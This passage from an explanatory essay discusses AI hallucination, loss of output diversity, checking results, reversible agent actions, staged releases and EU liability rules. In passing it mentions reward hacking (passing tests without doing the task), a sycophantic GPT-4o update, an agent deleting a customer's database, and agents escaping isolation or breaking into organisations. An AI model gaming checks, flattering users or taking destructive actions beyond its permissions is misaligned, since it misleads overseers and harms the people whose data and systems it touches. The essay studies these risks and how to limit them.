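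The loss of variety may not be inevitable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using story plots from ten different AI personas. It suggests that the loss may come from giving everyone the same set-up, and that designers can build variety in. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against generalising from earlier studies, which covered only a few combinations of models, tasks and users. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) adds that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which the person contributes. A novelist who writes a first draft alone and then asks a model for comments may keep more of her own ideas than one who starts from the model's plot.

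### Can a model say everything true and nothing false?

There is also a mathematical argument that variety and accuracy conflict. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) considers a model that learns a "language" from examples. A language here is an infinite set of valid strings of text, which one can think of as all the true statements. The model is given a list of candidate languages, but not which of them is the right one, K. It receives randomly chosen examples from K and must then produce valid strings that were not among them.

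Let Sₙ be the first n examples and Gₙ the set of strings that the model can produce after seeing them. The researchers define two goals:

$$\text{consistency: } G_n \subseteq K \setminus S_n \qquad\qquad \text{breadth: } G_n \supseteq K \setminus S_n$$

K \ Sₙ is the set of valid strings the model has not yet seen. A consistent model produces nothing outside that set, so it never hallucinates. A model with breadth can produce everything in the set. The probability of achieving each property must approach 1 as the number of examples grows.

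A simple case shows why the goals conflict. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, including negative ones. Either every whole number is valid, or only those from some unknown minimum upwards are. The lowest example so far is −40. A model that produces only numbers above −40 will never be wrong. But if every whole number is valid, it will leave out those below its lowest example, however many examples it is given. A model that also produces −41 will be wrong if −40 is the minimum. More examples can't show whether there is a minimum, because any finite list has a lowest number.

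The general proof works by contradiction. If a model achieved both goals, the strings it could produce would match the unseen valid strings exactly. Someone could then identify K by testing which strings the model could produce. But earlier mathematicians had proved that for most interesting lists of candidates, no method can identify K from valid examples alone. The proof covers every model that builds text one token at a time, including today's language models. If breadth is not required, a model can always become consistent.

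The theorem is less discouraging for real models than it sounds, because it concerns only whether a model could ever produce a string, not how often. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from its whole vocabulary could in principle produce any text, true or false. Such a model has breadth but counts as inconsistent even if it makes only one mistake in a billion replies, an error rate most users would be very happy with.

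The theorem also assumes that the model receives only valid examples. If it also receives examples labelled invalid, it can achieve both goals for any list of candidates. In the number example, it can treat every number as valid until it receives an invalid one. Developers already provide similar feedback when they fine-tune models on people's judgements of good and bad replies. Kalavasis and colleagues think such feedback could be crucial for reducing hallucination while preserving variety. But their result requires unlimited examples, and real feedback is limited and sometimes wrong.

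### Why models guess

A model can avoid inventing facts by leaving some questions unanswered, but many models guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem partly to initial training. They imagine using the model to sort statements, half of them valid and half random errors, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

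$$e \ge 2c - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

Here e is the share of statements the model produces that are false, and c is the share of statements it wrongly sorts as valid or false. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training data, and is usually small after initial training. For each person, one possible birthday is correct and 364 are wrong, so V/E is about 0.003. If the model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly and δ is 0.01, at least about 19% of the birthdays it produces will be false.

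For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate depends on how often those facts appear in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of them wrong after initial training. A developer could therefore roughly predict the rate of invented birthdays without knowing which ones the model will invent.

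Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few tests for hallucination would leave this incentive in place.

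For example, a test could take away k points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, guessing then pays only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a wrong answer loses three points, a right answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Some tests give partial credit for "I don't know", but that may not be enough to discourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), WildBench, a test based on real conversations, still seems to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor made-up details.

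### Checking results before use

Checking a model's ideas before using them removes the failures without making the model more cautious or its ideas less varied. AlphaEvolve's language models could propose strange programs because an evaluator rejected the bad ones. Mathematicians can check a model's ideas with a proof checker, and chemists can test them with experiments.

Testing is harder in some fields than in others. A computer can run thousands of programs automatically, but the antibiotic researchers could test only a tiny fraction of their candidates. Even a compound that succeeds in the laboratory needs years of clinical trials to show whether it is safe and effective in people.

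A checker that is nearly always right can still accept mostly bad ideas if good ones are rare. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a checker accepts 99% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones. From 1,000 ideas, it will accept about one good one and ten bad ones, so only about 9% of accepted ideas are good. If one idea in ten were good, the figure would be about 92%. A developer who encourages wilder ideas may therefore need a stricter checker than ordinary ideas require.

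Formal proof largely avoids this problem because a proof checker accepts almost no false theorems, but someone still has to state the right theorem. Test suites for ordinary software are weaker because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody included. A model may also find a way to pass the tests without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking.

### Saying "I don't know"

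A chatbot's answers usually go straight to the user, so the chatbot has to recognise the doubtful ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were no better at telling their successes from their failures on web and file tasks.

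Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot receives 100 questions. It is confident about 60 and gets 95% of them right, but it gets only half of the other 40 right. The pharmacy can let it answer everything or have it pass the doubtful questions to a pharmacist:

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Passed to the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Answers only when confident | 57 | 3 | 40 |

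The cautious setting prevents 20 wrong answers, but the pharmacist has to handle 40 questions, half of which the chatbot would have answered correctly. A test that counts only right answers would still score the reckless setting higher, 77 to 57. Three wrong answers remain, and they may be the most dangerous because the chatbot assigns them high confidence.

Abstaining when unsure can also suppress useful ideas. A model that proposed only proofs it was at least 75% sure of might never attempt a famous unsolved problem. A researcher could let the model guess freely while it looks for ideas, then require it to label each claim in its report as proved or suspected. This keeps the variety, but it reduces the harm only if the model follows the instruction and readers notice the labels.

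### Actions that can be undone

An agent can do less harm if its mistakes can be undone. It can edit a copy of a database, draft an email without sending it, or book a hall with free cancellation. If organising a conference takes 50 steps and only three can't be undone, a person can approve those three and leave the rest to the agent. The agent can still try unusual arrangements.

This takes some time and money, because the customer has to wait for approvals and cancellable bookings often cost more. People may also start approving requests without reading them, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

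A developer also has to know which actions are reversible, and that may be as hard to predict as the agent's behaviour. A backup that the agent couldn't reach would have made the deletion of the Replit customer's database much less serious. But a backup can't make private records secret again after an agent has read or published them. Confining an agent works only if the barrier around it holds, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

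### Releasing a model gradually

A company can release a model to a small share of its users first and halt the release if something goes wrong. This limits the number of people exposed to a fault that nobody predicted, and it doesn't make the model's outputs less varied. It can complement simulated conversations, because real users may try things that nobody tried with the old model.

A trial has to be large enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations. A trial of 20,000 conversations has only about an 18% chance of including a case. A trial of 300,000 has a 95% chance, but by then about three people will have received a dangerous answer. Gradual release therefore reduces the number of victims, but not to zero. Some of the people at risk, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car, never agreed to take part.

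The company also has to recognise the fault when it appears, and OpenAI's small trial of a GPT-4o update did not reveal that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI could withdraw that update, but a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them for anyone to download.

### When there is no good checker

Many people use language models for questions that no test can settle. A woman deciding whether to leave her husband can't try both choices and compare the results. A government can try out a new school curriculum, but it may not know for years whether the pupils benefited.

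Developers often use another model as the checker in such cases. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of replies and compared them with scores from several kinds of model. The models' scores matched the human ratings less closely when the replies were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. If such a model scores replies during training, it may score one of several equally good answers higher than the rest. Training can then make the other answers rarer, which reduces variety without improving quality.

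Adding a second model to check answers may not help much either. If two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous answers, only 1% will get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% will when they always miss the same ones. Models that produce similar metaphors don't necessarily make the same factual mistakes, but Blandfort and Pawar found that almost all models struggle with the same exam subjects, so a developer shouldn't assume that their mistakes are independent.

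When there is no good way to check a model's answers, it makes sense to use it for suggestions and leave the decision to someone who knows the situation and can change course. The woman might ask for several arguments on each side, and would lose little if one of them was poor. This works less well for someone who is ill, frightened or inclined to trust whatever the chatbot tells them. If the harm could be severe and irreversible, and nobody can tell good answers from bad ones, a few extra ideas are a poor reason to accept a less predictable model.

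### Who should pay for the harm that remains?

Some harm will get past these safeguards, and the rules on compensation affect how hard companies try to prevent it. Courts often ask whether a harm was foreseeable when they decide who was responsible. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that this test works badly for AI. Ordinary users judge a model by what they know about people, so they often fail to foresee its mistakes. Developers could foresee more of these mistakes by testing the model thoroughly, but they have the least incentive to do so.

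A developer can save money by not testing, even when testing would prevent a larger loss to users. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cost its users €20 million, so the expected loss is €2 million. The developer could find and fix the fault with €1 million of testing. If victims can prove their case only one time in five, the developer expects to pay €0.4 million in compensation, which is less than the cost of testing. If it had to pay for the whole loss, testing would be cheaper. Testing can also create evidence against the developer, because a company that finds a fault and releases the model anyway can't claim ignorance.

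Rane proposes that courts should presume that AI behaves less predictably than people and that it should not make decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could overturn these presumptions by publishing a full account of the model's behaviour and having independent testers test the model on a representative sample of real uses. Rane also doubts that companies should be able to blame the user. In a case about a fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla argued that the driver should have intervened, but the jury did not accept this as an excuse.

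The proposal would make it expensive for developers not to look for faults, but it could also delay useful systems. A hospital might have to wait for a cancer-detection network even if the network was already more accurate than the hospital's doctors. Testing also can't reveal every fault. Experts did not foresee emergent misalignment, so a rule based on foreseeability might not compensate someone harmed by a similar surprise.

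The law can compensate people without requiring proof that anyone foresaw the harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe three kinds of liability. Under fault-based liability, the victim must prove that someone acted carelessly or meant to cause harm. Under strict liability, whoever runs a risky activity pays if the risk leads to harm, even if they were careful. Under product liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

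Proving a defect in a neural network can be very hard. Fernández Llorca and colleagues illustrate this with imagined accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. Even if the company hands over its documents, training data and records, an expert may struggle to show what went wrong. In some countries, the victim may also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. With a neural network, that could mean training a new version, which might have different faults.

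### The new European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, and a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

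The directive also requires a court to presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the victim can show that it probably existed. The same rule applies to whether the defect caused the harm. The company can try to prove otherwise. This reduces the advantage that a developer gets from a network nobody can explain.

The rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. They don't cover purely financial losses, so they wouldn't have helped Jake Moffatt recover his air fare. Businesses can't claim under them either, which excludes most of the organisations that agents broke into in 2026. These victims have to rely on contracts or other laws.

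A company can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is stricter than asking what the company knew, so a developer can't protect itself by refusing to test. But if a network develops a fault that no existing method could have revealed, the person it injures may have to bear the loss, except in countries that don't allow this defence.
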